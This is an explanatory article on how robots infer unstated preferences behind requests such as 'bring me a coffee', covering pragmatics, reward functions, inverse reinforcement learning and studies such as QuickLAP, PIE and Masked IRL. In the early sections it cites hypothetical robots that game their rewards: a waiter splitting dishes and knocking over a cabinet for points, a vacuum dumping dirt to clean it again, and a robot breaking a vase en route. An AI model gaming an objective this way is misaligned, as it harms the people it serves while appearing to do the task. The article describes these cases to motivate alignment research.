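# How robots infer what people want from ordinary requests

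## What does an ordinary request leave unsaid?

When people ask a service robot to fetch, carry, tidy or serve something, they mostly say it in the few words they would use with a colleague. Those words name the task but give little idea of how to do it. Roboticists study how a robot can infer the rest. Their work goes by names such as preference learning, reward learning and value alignment, and often draws on linguistics and the psychology of choice.

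A request is underspecified when several different actions would satisfy it but the person wants only some of them. For example, suppose someone at an office desk tells a robot, "Bring me a coffee." The robot can take the short way behind the chairs or the long way round the meeting table. It can hurry, or go slowly because the cup is full. It can put the cup beside the keyboard, on the far corner of the desk or into the person's hand. If the person is on a call when it arrives, it can speak up, set the cup down in silence or wait by the door.

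The sentence leaves three kinds of gap. The first is reference, meaning which object or place the speaker has in mind. There may be two pots on the counter, and two desks where she sometimes sits. The second is the goal, meaning the outcome she is after. She probably wants to drink the coffee herself while it is hot, but ten minutes before a meeting it may be for a visitor. The third is preference, meaning how she wants the robot to do the task, including its route and speed, where it puts the cup, and whether it keeps quiet during her call. These categories overlap a little (someone who only ever drinks decaf has a preference that also settles which pot she means), but the robot needs different evidence for each. It can often work out the reference by looking round the room, and the goal by using common sense. Neither helps much with preference, because two people at neighbouring desks can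 want opposite things.

*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier household robots and simulated agents for interpreting requests without evidence about the person they are serving. Told to "prepare an apple", such a system uses its surroundings or what people generally do to decide whether to wash the apple or cut it.

### Why people leave things out

Short requests are normal cooperative speech. A colleague would find it strange to hear "Bring me a coffee, at walking pace, not over my laptop, and don't say anything if I'm on the phone." In lectures at Harvard in 1967, the philosopher Paul Grice set out the standard account of why people leave such details out. Its central idea, the Cooperative Principle, is that speakers contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005)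 lists the more detailed maxims under this principle. The two that matter most here concern quantity, and under them speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more.

Because listeners rely on speakers to follow these maxims, they can work out things that nobody has said. Someone who hears "Could you close the door?" closes the door instead of answering yes. In one of Grice's examples, a driver mentions that he is low on gas, and a passer-by replies that there is a station around the corner. The reply would be pointless if the station were shut, so the driver concludes that it is probably open. Grice called such an unspoken conclusion a conversational implicature. Its distinguishing feature is that the speaker can cancel it without contradiction, in this case by adding "but I don't know whether it is open". Similarly, "Bring me a coffee" suggests fairly soon, but the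 speaker can cancel that by adding "no rush".

Grice's account explains why an ordinary request is short, but it doesn't give robot builders a procedure for filling in what was left unsaid. It also assumes that both parties share a goal and know that they do. The maxims often conflict, and some critics find them too vague to explain many of the inferences people draw.

The linguist George Kingsley Zipf had explained the same thing in terms of effort. His principle of least effort, published in 1949, holds that people try to minimize the total work they expect to do, in speech as in anything else. Horn, in *Economy and Redundancy in a Dualistic Model of Natural Language*, describes Zipf's view that speakers' and listeners' interests pull a language in opposite directions, since speakers would prefer one word to cover every meaning and listeners would want a separate word for each. Horn sees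 the same conflict in Grice's maxims, under which speakers should say enough but "say no more than you must".

Zipf's version has a hole in it, which Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, credit earlier linguists with spotting. A speaker with only one word would save nothing, since she would spend her time clearing up confusion. Their own argument avoids the problem by measuring uncertainty. If M is the set of things a speaker might mean, and P(m) is the probability of each one, the listener's uncertainty in bits is

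H[M] = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m).

Suppose the listener also knows the context C, which covers the room, the conversation so far and general knowledge of the world. If the context is informative, the average remaining uncertainty, H[M|C], is smaller than H[M]. An efficient speaker uses words only to resolve that remaining uncertainty, so an efficient language will look ambiguous to anyone who hears it without the context.

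If the cup could go in any of four equally likely places on the desk, the uncertainty is two bits. For a colleague who has brought coffee to this desk before, the uncertainty is zero because he knows the cup goes to the left of the keyboard, so the speaker is right not to mention it. The proof assumes, as Piantadosi and colleagues state openly, that speaker and listener have the same or very similar expectations and the same ability to use context. They were writing about human languages, and tested their predictions on English, German and Dutch. The assumption fails for a robot that arrived on Monday, because it lacks the two bits of information that the speaker leaves out because everyone else knows them.

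### Doing the task and failing the person

A robot that carries out only the words of a request can cause damage the request didn't mention. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes a hypothetical robot waiter that earns one point for every dish it serves and loses value by being slow. The points give it reason to track dirt across the furniture, since cleaning up takes time, and to knock over the wine cabinet if the cabinet is in the way. It could also collect more points by splitting each dish into several smaller ones. In a simpler case, a person called Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest path runs through a vase. The robot can predict that the vase will break, but its objective doesn't count that as a loss.

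Shah and Krasheninnikov think people forget to mention what should stay as it is because there are so many such things, and those things usually stay that way without anyone asking. A blanket rule to disturb as little as possible is a poor fix. A robot asked for coffee might buy a cup rather than make one, since making it would have an "impact" on the water and the coffee machine. They prefer to have the robot treat the state of the room as evidence of what people want. An intact vase in a room that Alice has used for a long time suggests that she has been taking care around it. Their small simulated rooms also exposed a weakness in this approach, because a vase far from Alice's usual path would have survived whether she cared about it or not.

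These hand-built cases predate the current generation of language models (systems trained on text that can interpret and produce language) and vision-language models, which also take images. The newer systems have far more common sense to draw on. Xu and colleagues found that every language model they tested met the literal instruction more than 95 per cent of the time, though they checked only whether the plan addressed the stated objective. The same models planned much worse when they had to infer a person's preference from examples of past behaviour than when the researchers stated it. This suggests that following the literal request is now easier than working out the preferences it leaves unsaid. The tests took place in simulated homes and shops, so they don't show how a physical robot would perform.

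### Putting a preference into numbers

To act on a preference, a robot needs it in a form it can compute with, usually one built from features. A feature is a measurable property of a situation, such as the robot's distance from a laptop. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) points out that people rarely mention features when they ask for something. One person wants the robot to keep away from electronics and another wants it to hold the cup low over the table so that a spill does less damage, but both just ask for coffee.

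A weight is a number saying how much a feature counts, for or against, in the robot's choice. Multiply each feature by its weight, add up the results, and the sum is a score for the whole behaviour. The formula that produces the score is the reward function, commonly written

R(τ) = θ · Φ(τ),

where τ (tau) is the path the robot takes, Φ(τ) is the list of feature values along that path, and θ (theta) is the list of weights. Here are two invented routes for the coffee, with a weight of −1 for each second of travel and −10 for each second that the cup spends above the laptop:

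| Route | Travel time | Time above the laptop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the desk | 20 s | 3 s | −50 |
| Round the desk | 28 s | 0 s | −28 |

The robot goes around the laptop. If the laptop's weight were −2 instead, the straight route would score −26, which is higher than the detour's −28, and the robot would carry the cup over the keyboard. It would do the same if it had no laptop feature, and then no adjustment of the weight on travel time could express the person's worry. A wrong weight and a missing feature can therefore cause the same bad delivery but need different repairs. The sum is also a simplification. An empty cup above a laptop is harmless, but separate terms for "cup is full" and "above the laptop" can't capture that unless someone adds a feature for the combination.

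Some requirements are hard constraints, which no preference may override. Avoiding collisions is one example. The robot rejects every route that would hit someone and scores only the routes that remain. If hitting a colleague instead carried a large negative weight in the sum, a large enough benefit elsewhere could outweigh it.

The robot has to learn the weights from the person, who won't list them. She can give a demonstration, showing the task done as she wants it, either by carrying the cup herself or by guiding the robot's arm. She can also give a correction, a remark or a push during or after the robot's action that signals the action was wrong. If she guides the arm around the laptop and close to the table, the path alone doesn't reveal whether she was protecting the laptop, limiting the height of a possible spill or just moving her arm in the most comfortable way. "Don't spill coffee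 on my laptop!" immediately shows what she wants to protect and why, but not how long a detour she would accept. Methods that learn from demonstrations usually treat people as noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often, but not always.

### Acting on an objective the robot does not know

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who set a machine going and cannot easily interfere with it had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This is the alignment problem, and it arises even when a robot runs an errand. Writing the purpose down more carefully cannot guarantee that it is the right one. In an old textbook example, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The alternative is for the robot to act on the person's objective without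 being given all of it beforehand. It should remain uncertain what the objective is and treat what the person does and says as evidence about it.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalised the idea as a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now call an assistance game. The person knows the weights, while the robot starts with only a probability for each set of weights she might have. Both receive the same reward, which is hers. (The robot should learn that she wants coffee in the morning without coming to want coffee itself.) The older method, inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from behaviour to the reward function that would explain it, and assumes that the person behaves as though no robot were watching. In the game, she has a reason to teach the robot what she wants. In one of the paper's examples,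 a person can make two items of office supplies, and then a robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips. A robot that saw this would reasonably infer that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 but leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50.

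All of this assumes that she knows the 0.51. In the game as defined, she knows the weights from the start and they stay fixed. Ten years later, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that the human knows the objective and the robot at first does not. Like the earlier work, it also assumes that both players know the robot's starting beliefs, so the person can in principle calculate what the robot will conclude from anything she does. Someone asking for coffee between two calls probably knows and calculates less than this.

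Psychologists have reasons to doubt even the first part. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviewed two decades of experiments on how people make decisions and described how methods of asking that ought to be equivalent give systematically different answers. When people choose between two options and then put a price on each, the two rankings can come out in opposite orders, which researchers call a preference reversal. A person who was just reading off a stored preference shouldn't produce one. Lichtenstein and Slovic's conclusion for general readers, in *The Construction of Preference*, a later collection of this research, is that people often make up their preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available, and that those cues can mislead them.

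The finding comes from decision experiments and probably applies to some errands more than others. Someone who has kept her cup to the left of the keyboard for ten years clearly has a preference about where it goes. But if no robot has ever interrupted her during a call, she may have no view on whether it should until one is standing beside her. Whether it asks "Shall I wait?" or "Shall I leave it here?" may then affect the view she forms, so that the question partly produces the answer it was meant to measure.

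Xu and colleagues cite this research, then define the robot's job as recovering a hidden preference from past behaviour. This is a sensible choice for a test, because every example in their collection includes a record of the preference behind it, so there is always a right answer to score against. No such record exists for the person at the desk, and she may not have decided yet on some points.

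## How does a robot infer how much each thing matters to a person?

To estimate how much each thing matters to a person, the robot considers different sets of weights and checks how well each set would explain her behaviour. This method is called inverse reinforcement learning.

### From a choice to a weight

The score for a path τ is still R(τ) = θ · Φ(τ), the weighted sum of its features. To connect scores with behaviour, the robot needs a model of how people choose. Under the noisily rational model, a person with weights θ takes path τ with probability

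P(τ | θ) = exp(β R(τ)) / Σ exp(β R(τ′)).

The exponential function, exp, turns any score into a positive number, and higher scores into larger ones. The sum runs over every path τ′ she could have taken, including τ, so the probabilities add up to one. β (beta) measures how reliably she picks the better option. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to taking the best path every time. Many systems set β to 1.

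Bayes' rule then works backwards from the path to the weights:

P(θ | τ) = P(τ | θ) P(θ) / P(τ).

P(θ) is the prior, the probability the robot assigned to those weights before it saw anything. P(θ | τ) is the probability it should assign to them after seeing the path. P(τ) is the probability of the path averaged over all the weights under consideration, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

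Suppose the person carries her own coffee while the robot watches. One route is 2 m long and passes over a laptop, and the other is 3 m long and avoids it. Under hypothesis A, she cares only about distance, with a penalty of 1 per metre. Under hypothesis B, she also cares about the laptop, and passing over it adds a penalty of 3.

| Hypothesis | Score of the 2 m route | Score of the 3 m route | Probability of taking the 3 m route |
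|---|---|---|---|
| A: only distance matters | −2 | −3 | 0.27 |
| B: the laptop matters too | −5 | −3 | 0.88 |

She takes the long route. People sometimes take the worse option, so with β at 1, someone who cared only about distance would still do this with probability e⁻³ / (e⁻² + e⁻³), or 0.27. Someone who also minded about the laptop would do it with probability e⁻³ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻³), or 0.88. If the robot started with equal probabilities for these two possibilities, its probability that she minds about the laptop is now 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 0.77. A second demonstration of the long route raises it to 0.91.

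The second step treats the two trips as separate decisions. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes the same assumption for robots that learn from a mixture of demonstrations, pushes and rankings. For any given set of weights, the robot treats each kind of evidence as independent of the others, so it can multiply their probabilities. This assumption makes the robot count one decision twice if she took the long route on Tuesday only because she had taken it on Monday.

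The robot can be 91 per cent sure that she minds about the laptop without knowing how much she minds. Under a hypothesis C, in which crossing the laptop costs 10, the probability that she takes the long route is more than 0.99, compared with 0.88 under B, so even two demonstrations barely separate the two hypotheses. A longer detour would separate them. If the only way round were 6 m, someone with a laptop cost of 3 would take it about 27 per cent of the time, and someone with a cost of 10 would take it almost always. The robot learns the size of a weight from choices in which the person has to give up something substantial, and an ordinary morning in an office may not contain many of those.

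### Misjudging how reliably people choose

These figures all use β = 1. The next table shows what the robot would believe with other values of β, after seeing one trip by the long route and then after seeing a second trip by the short one.

| Assumed β | Probability of B after one long trip | Probability of B after one long and one short trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
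| 10 | above 0.9999 | below 0.0001 |

At 0.1 the robot learns almost nothing, because it treats her choices as nearly random. At 10, one trip takes it from near-certainty that she cares about the laptop to near-certainty that she doesn't, even though she may have been distracted during that trip.

Assuming too high a β seems to damage the robot's estimates more than assuming too low a one. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found this in tests with simulated people who gave demonstrations, made comparisons and pressed an emergency stop. The paper also proves that when a person chooses badly, the probability the model gives to that choice under her true weights falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the example, if she cares only about distance but takes the long way by accident, a robot assuming a β of 1 gives that slip a probability of 0.27,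 and a robot assuming a β of 10 gives it 0.00005.

One repair is to assume that people sometimes choose by accident. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues, which assumes that people follow the noisily rational model 90 per cent of the time and otherwise choose at random. In the coffee example, a robot that assumed a β of 10 but made this allowance would give B a probability of about 95 per cent after one long trip. That is still high, but a few contrary trips could reverse the robot's conclusion without immediately making it certain of the opposite.

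It would be better to measure β for each person, but her choices alone don't reveal it. The formula multiplies the weights by β, so doubling β and halving every weight leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The robot therefore can't distinguish someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly from someone with mild preferences who chooses carefully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward. In practice, this means watching the person do something when the robot already knows what she wants.

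Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, had the robot infer a person's weights and skill together, with each weight confined to a fixed range. In their simulations, the errors were on average about a hundredth of those from inference that started with wrong assumptions about the person's preferences and expertise. That is a weak baseline, since a robot that is badly wrong about both is easy to outperform, but the result does show how much wrong assumptions can increase the errors.

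β can only describe mistakes that are more or less random, and people also make systematic ones. In a grid-based simulation from *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see far enough ahead to notice another one. A robot that assumes she is noisily rational takes her to have weighed both, and concludes that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much as the distant one, or more. Across the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of people's irrationality did much more harm than the irrationality itself. A robot that knew a person was short-sighted could still learn a good deal from her.

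### Leaving a feature off the list

A missing feature also misleads the robot about the features it does have. Suppose the robot in the coffee example has no feature for the laptop and considers only two possibilities, that each metre carries a penalty of 1 or that distance carries no penalty. The long route has a probability of 0.27 under the first and 0.5 under the second. After one demonstration the robot is 65 per cent sure of the false conclusion that she doesn't mind how far she walks, and after two it is 78 per cent sure.

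More demonstrations of the same kind make this worse, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the explanations the robot started with. In Mehta and Losey's example, a factory worker wants to teach a new robot arm to attach a chair leg. If nobody has programmed a feature for the leg's angle, the robot has to explain the worker's guidance using the features it has. Mehta and Losey drop the list of features and train a neural network to score situations directly. Newer methods, such as the one in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, use language to change the list.

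### Combining a push with a remark

Demonstrating a whole task takes time, so people often prefer to let the robot start and then intervene when it does something wrong. Pushing the robot is a quick and precise way to correct it, but a push is hard to interpret. Someone who pushes the robot's arm away from her laptop may also be pushing it away from the desk where she wants her coffee. A robot that learns from the push alone will conclude that she cares more about the laptop and less about getting her coffee.

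*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses what a person says while pushing the robot to work out which of the resulting changes she meant. The method subtracts the feature totals of the robot's planned path from those of the path after the push. This gives ΔΦ, the change in each feature that the push caused. A version of the noisily rational model then treats the push as evidence about her weights. It assumes that people push in directions that improve the path by their own standards, and that they dislike making large corrections. If the robot has only the push to go on, it moves each weight in proportion to the change in its feature.

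The robot sends the remark to a language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) twice. Each time, the model also receives the feature changes, the robot's current weights and descriptions of the features. In the first call, it marks which features are relevant to the remark. In the second, it proposes how far each weight should move, μ (mu), and gives a confidence m between 0 and 1. For "Stay away from the cones", the model should mark one feature as relevant and propose a large, confident shift. For "Stay away!" beside a cone and a puddle, it should mark both features and propose smaller, less confident shifts.

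QuickLAP then updates the weight of each feature i as follows:

new θᵢ = old θᵢ + (σᵢ² ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λᵢ σᵢ² + 1).

Here σᵢ² (sigma squared) is the uncertainty of the language model's proposal, which is close to zero when confidence is high and very large when it is low. Λᵢ (lambda) measures how strongly the robot favors keeping the old weight. In the experiments it was about 1 for features the language model marked as relevant and about a million for the rest, so weights unrelated to the remark normally barely change.

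Suppose the push raises the laptop-distance feature by 0.4 and lowers the progress-towards-the-desk feature by 0.3. These numbers and the language model's replies are invented. Here σ² is roughly ((1 − m)/m)².

| What the robot receives | Change in laptop weight | Change in progress weight |
|---|---|---|
| The push alone | +0.40 | −0.30 |
| The push and "Careful!" (shift 1, confidence 0.2) | +0.44 | about 0 |
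| The push and "Keep away from my laptop" (shift 2, confidence 0.8) | +1.91 | about 0 |

When the remark is vague, the weight the robot gives the laptop changes about as much as it would have from the push alone, whereas a clear remark lets the language model's proposal mainly determine it. As long as the language model marks only the laptop as relevant, the robot no longer concludes in either case that she cares less about getting her coffee.

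The appendix limits each proposed shift to at most five times the change that the push produced in the same feature. This keeps the language model from making wild adjustments, but it also means that the robot can't learn from a remark about something the push didn't change. For example, if she moves the arm sideways without slowing it and says "and slower, please", the robot learns nothing about speed.

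### How well QuickLAP worked

In simulation, Abi Nader and colleagues knew the true weights, so they could measure the error in the robot's estimates. Their measure compares the relative sizes of the weights, and lower is better. The first test used a simulated robot arm carrying a block past an obstacle. Six different remarks, including "AHH!", accompanied the pushes. The error was 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.044 with QuickLAP, a cut of 56 per cent.

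The second test put a simulated car in four road scenes, with a simulated driver who corrected it up to four times. The table includes a simpler alternative in which the language model only marks the relevant features, and how much each one matters is inferred from the push.

| Scene | Push only | Push with relevant features marked | QuickLAP | QuickLAP's cut from push only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
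| Two lanes, one cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Three lanes, with another car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 23% |
| Four lanes, several of each hazard | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 35% |

The paper's abstract reports a reduction in error of more than 70 per cent, but that holds only for the two simplest driving scenes, not for the two busier ones or the robot arm. Adding language to the pushes still helped when the wording was vague. Averaged over the driving scenes, the error was 0.51 with pushes alone, 0.28 when the driver also said "Be careful", and 0.17 when he instead said "Steer clear of the cone".

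A version that used only the language model's proposals did about as well as the full method in these simulations, and very slightly better with the robot arm. The language model's input still included which features the push had changed, and without that information the version did much worse on vague remarks. The simulations therefore support giving a language model physical context, but they don't show that adding the push to the final calculation improves accuracy.

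The evidence for that comes from two studies with people. In a pilot study, 12 expert users corrected a simulated Franka arm with a 3D mouse while explaining their corrections aloud. QuickLAP and the language-only version both had lower errors than pushes alone, and their errors were again similar. In the main study, 15 non-experts drove a simulated car with a real steering wheel. Each participant saw the behaviour to teach, corrected the car by steering and speaking, and then saw what it had learned.

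| Measure (15 non-experts) | Push only | Language only | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in learned weights (lower is better) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Rating: understood the person | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| Rating: worked with the person | 2.40 | 3.23 | 3.50 |
| Rating: easy to use | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.53 |
| Rating: predictable | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.80 |
| Average rank (3 is best) | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2.53 |

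QuickLAP's error was significantly lower than either alternative's (p = .040 against pushes and p = .015 against language), and participants ranked it significantly higher than both. It scored significantly better than pushes alone for understanding and collaboration, but the differences in ease of use and predictability could be due to chance. Its error was about 21 per cent lower than with pushes alone, a much smaller reduction than in the best simulated results.

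The language-only version lost its advantage because people didn't talk like the simulated driver. They said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any of the car's features. One participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. Another said "coin" for "cone", which the language model interpreted correctly because the scene contained a cone and no coins. Abi Nader and colleagues treat these cases as a reason to keep the push in the calculation, which seems right, although they didn't test contradictory input systematically. The method also depends on the language model's confidence being well calibrated, which they describe as an open problem.

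Neither study used a physical robot. The participants were conveying a behaviour that the researchers had chosen, so the studies also didn't measure how well the method discovers what a person wants. Recording, transcribing and interpreting a remark took roughly three to six seconds, so a robot carrying coffee at walking pace would be well past the laptop before it learned anything from the remark.

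### Learning from someone who is busy

People working alongside a robot don't always stop to correct it. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, tried to learn more from the work itself. Their method, PIE (preference learning from implicit and explicit feedback), assumes that the weights behind a person's own actions are also the ones the robot should follow.

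In the test, a robot fetches pizza ingredients and a person assembles them. Both know the recipe, but the robot doesn't know what order the person prefers (such as cheese before sauce) or how many ingredients the person wants on the shared workspace at once. The robot starts with a list of eight features that describe these preferences.

PIE treats each action the person takes as better than the others she could have taken at that moment. If she puts the cheese on while the sauce is also within reach, the weight for "cheese first" goes up. She can also press one button to approve of what the robot has just done, or another to object. Approval counts in favour of the robot's action over its alternatives. An objection is less informative, because it only means that something else would have been better. The noisily rational model assigns a probability to each of these events, and PIE looks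 for the weights that make the whole record most likely.

In 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, the robot's average error in the weights was 0.15 with both buttons and actions, 0.25 with buttons alone, and 0.24 with actions alone. The simulated person was an unusually good teacher, who pressed a button at every step and always pressed the right one.

In these simulations, the error generally increased when the robot misjudged how reliably people acted, especially when it took a less reliable person for a very reliable one. Underestimating reliability could also increase the error. The largest error in the main comparison, 0.44, came from a robot that learned only from the buttons and set β at 0.1, so it treated faultless answers as almost random.

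The researchers then recruited 21 people, 16 of them students, to make three pizzas each with a real Franka arm. A second robot, Shutter, spoke to them and occasionally reminded them to give feedback. Each person first made a practice pizza with a simple preference, so the researchers could estimate that person's β, and then chose a preference from a set. The researchers ran the learning method on the recorded data afterwards, so the results don't show what it is like to work with a robot that has adapted.

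| Evidence used (21 people) | Error in weights | Robot actions that conflicted with the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1.005 | 47% |
| Actions only | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36% |

The second column comes from simulating how a robot would act on the weights it had learned. Combining the evidence gave the best estimate of the weights, but learning from actions alone gave slightly fewer conflicts. The overall difference in error between the three methods was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = .07), and Candon and colleagues advise caution about the result. The study gives stronger evidence that people's ordinary actions contain useful information than that PIE is the best way to combine it with the buttons.

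The assumption of shared weights can also fail. Someone may carry her own coffee over her laptop every morning because she trusts her own hands, but be horrified to see a robot do it. PIE would infer from her behaviour that the robot may do it too. PIE is probably better suited to preferences about a shared result, such as the order of toppings, than to preferences about how a machine should behave around people.

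### What the state of a room reveals

A robot with nobody to watch can still learn from the state of the room, as Shah and Krasheninnikov proposed with the example of Alice's unbroken vase. Their 2019 method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, starts from one snapshot of the room and assumes that someone has been acting on their preferences there for some time. For each set of weights, it adds up the probabilities of the histories that could have led to the snapshot. A set of weights becomes more credible if it makes the present state of the room likely.

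Suppose Alice has walked past the vase 20 times (the numbers here are invented). If she didn't care about it, she would have had a 10 per cent chance of breaking it each time, so it would still be intact with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If she did care, suppose it would certainly be intact. A robot that started from equal odds would now be 89 per cent sure that she cares. If the vase were far from her usual path, with a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident each time, the robot would be only 50.5 per cent sure.

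The robot infers preferences from signs of effort. A basket of apples beside a tree suggests that Alice wants apples, because someone had to pick them. Dust on the vase is weak evidence about whether she likes dust, since it would settle there under almost any preferences. The robot can therefore learn what to pursue and what to leave alone without a demonstration or a correction.

Checking every possible history would take far too long even in a small room, so the researchers found an efficient way to search for the weights that best explain the snapshot. The method worked in small grid worlds where the robot already had the relevant features and knew exactly what every action would do. The researchers thought the need to know what every action would do made the method especially hard to use in real buildings, because a robot can't reconstruct the past without knowing how the world works,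 and it can't learn that from a single snapshot.

A room can also mislead the robot about what Alice wants now. If her room is a mess, its state gives the robot no reason to value tidiness, even if she has just asked it to tidy up. In their tests, Shah and Krasheninnikov added the reward inferred from the room to the reward for the requested task, using a number to set the balance between them. They regarded this as a stopgap and thought a robot should ideally notice when the two conflict and ask Alice what to do.

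## How does a robot work out which things matter at all?

If a robot's feature list is incomplete and has no feature for the laptop, changing its other weights won't make it take the laptop into account. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* identifies two other faults. A list can include things the person doesn't care about, or it can be at the wrong level of generality, so that the robot tracks laptops when the person is worried about electronics.

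If a robot's list of features includes irrelevant ones, it can ignore them by giving them a weight of zero, but it may not be able to tell which ones are irrelevant. Suppose a person shows the robot how to carry coffee without passing over a laptop, and a wooden bowl stands right beside the laptop in every demonstration. Any path that avoids one also avoids the other, so a penalty of 3 for going near the laptop explains the person's behaviour exactly as well as a penalty of 3 for going near the bowl, or 1.5 for each. More demonstrations with the same arrangement won't help. If the robot puts the whole penalty on the bowl and somebody then moves the bowl, the robot will steer round it and carry the coffee over the laptop.

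If a feature is too narrow, changing its weight doesn't help. In a room with a phone and no laptop, the value of a laptop feature is zero, so multiplying it by any weight still gives zero. If a feature is too broad, the robot can't distinguish between things that the person treats differently. Someone may want to protect her laptop and not care about the old phone on the same desk, but a single "electronics" feature gives both the same weight.

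### Asking a language model what is relevant

Engineers used to list the relevant features themselves or have the robot learn them from a lot of data. Language-guided abstraction uses a language model for part of this work. It turns the scene into a text list of objects and their visible properties, asks the model which of them matter for the stated task, and drops the rest.

This works if the request mentions or implies everything that matters. A person who says "throw away the can" may also want the robot to keep away from electronics, but her words give the model no reason to keep the laptop or the electric drill on the list. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, looked for such missing preferences in people's behaviour. Their method compares two demonstrations of the same request in different scenes. If the person moves differently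 in a way that the request doesn't explain, the method gives GPT-4 descriptions of both scenes and prompts it for a hidden preference that could explain a change. The descriptions leave out the movements because they are hard to put into words.

GPT-4 replies with several candidate preferences and a probability for each. If one stands out, such as "avoid electronics", the robot uses it in a second query to choose the features; otherwise, it asks her. Peng and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm, with users, and on Spot, a four-legged robot, and found that it captured preferences the earlier method missed. It depends on having two suitable demonstrations. If the laptop is on the table both times, her behaviour won't change, so the robot will have no difference to explain.

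### Making sense of "stay away"

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines a single demonstration with whatever the person says about it. A robot arm carries a coffee mug across a table with a laptop on it and a person nearby. The robot represents each moment as 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its orientation, and seven for the locations of the person, the laptop and the table's surface. A neural network computes a reward directly from these numbers and the instruction, without a hand-written list of features, so it can learn to rely on any number that happens to vary with the demonstrations.

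Suppose the person guides the robot's arm around her laptop and says only "Stay away". Masked IRL sends a language model, GPT-5, the remark, the demonstrated path, and the shortest path between the same two points, which represents what the robot would have done if the person had no preferences. GPT-5 has to explain why the paths differ. Since the demonstrated path goes around the laptop, GPT-5 should expand the remark to "Stay away from the laptop". If several expansions fit, it returns all of them, and each becomes an extra training example.

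A second model, GPT-4o, then reads the expanded instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). This list of marks is the mask. The simplest way to use it would be to delete everything marked 0, but then one wrong mark would hide something important from the robot for good. Masked IRL uses a penalty instead. It trains the network to minimize

L = L_IRL + λ L_mask, where L_mask is the average of Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|.

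The first term, L_IRL, is small when the demonstrated paths are probable under the noisily rational model. In the second term, s is the robot's description of one moment, s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same description after a random nudge to number j, r is the reward, and mⱼ is the mark for number j. If GPT-4o has marked the table's height as irrelevant and nudging it moves the reward from 2.0 to 2.5, that adds 0.5 to the penalty. The same change after a nudge to the laptop's position adds nothing, because its mark is 1 and the factor in front becomes zero. The constant λ (lambda) sets how much weight the penalty gets relative to fitting the demonstrations, so a number that GPT-4o wrongly marked irrelevant can still influence the reward if the demonstrations strongly support it.

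The simulated tests used five properties that a person might care about, such as the mug's distance from the laptop or its tilt. Each could count in a path's favour, count against it or not matter, which gives 242 possible preferences, excluding the case where nothing matters. The researchers measured the win rate, which is how often the learned reward gives the better of two paths the higher score, as judged by the true preference. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Masked IRL's win rate was up to 15 per cent higher than that of a network given the instruction but no mask. The unmasked network needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well, though the abstract gives this figure as a maximum and the results section gives it as an average. Deleting the numbers that the mask marked 0 worked well with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's.

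Hwang and colleagues made instructions vague by either leaving out the object ("Stay close") or giving only the object ("Table"). GPT-5's suggestions included the intended instruction 76.4 per cent of the time. Expanding the instruction changed the masks.

| Instruction given to GPT-4o | Share of selected numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that it selected |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
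| Vague, then expanded by GPT-5 | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Clear from the start | 78.9% | 100% |

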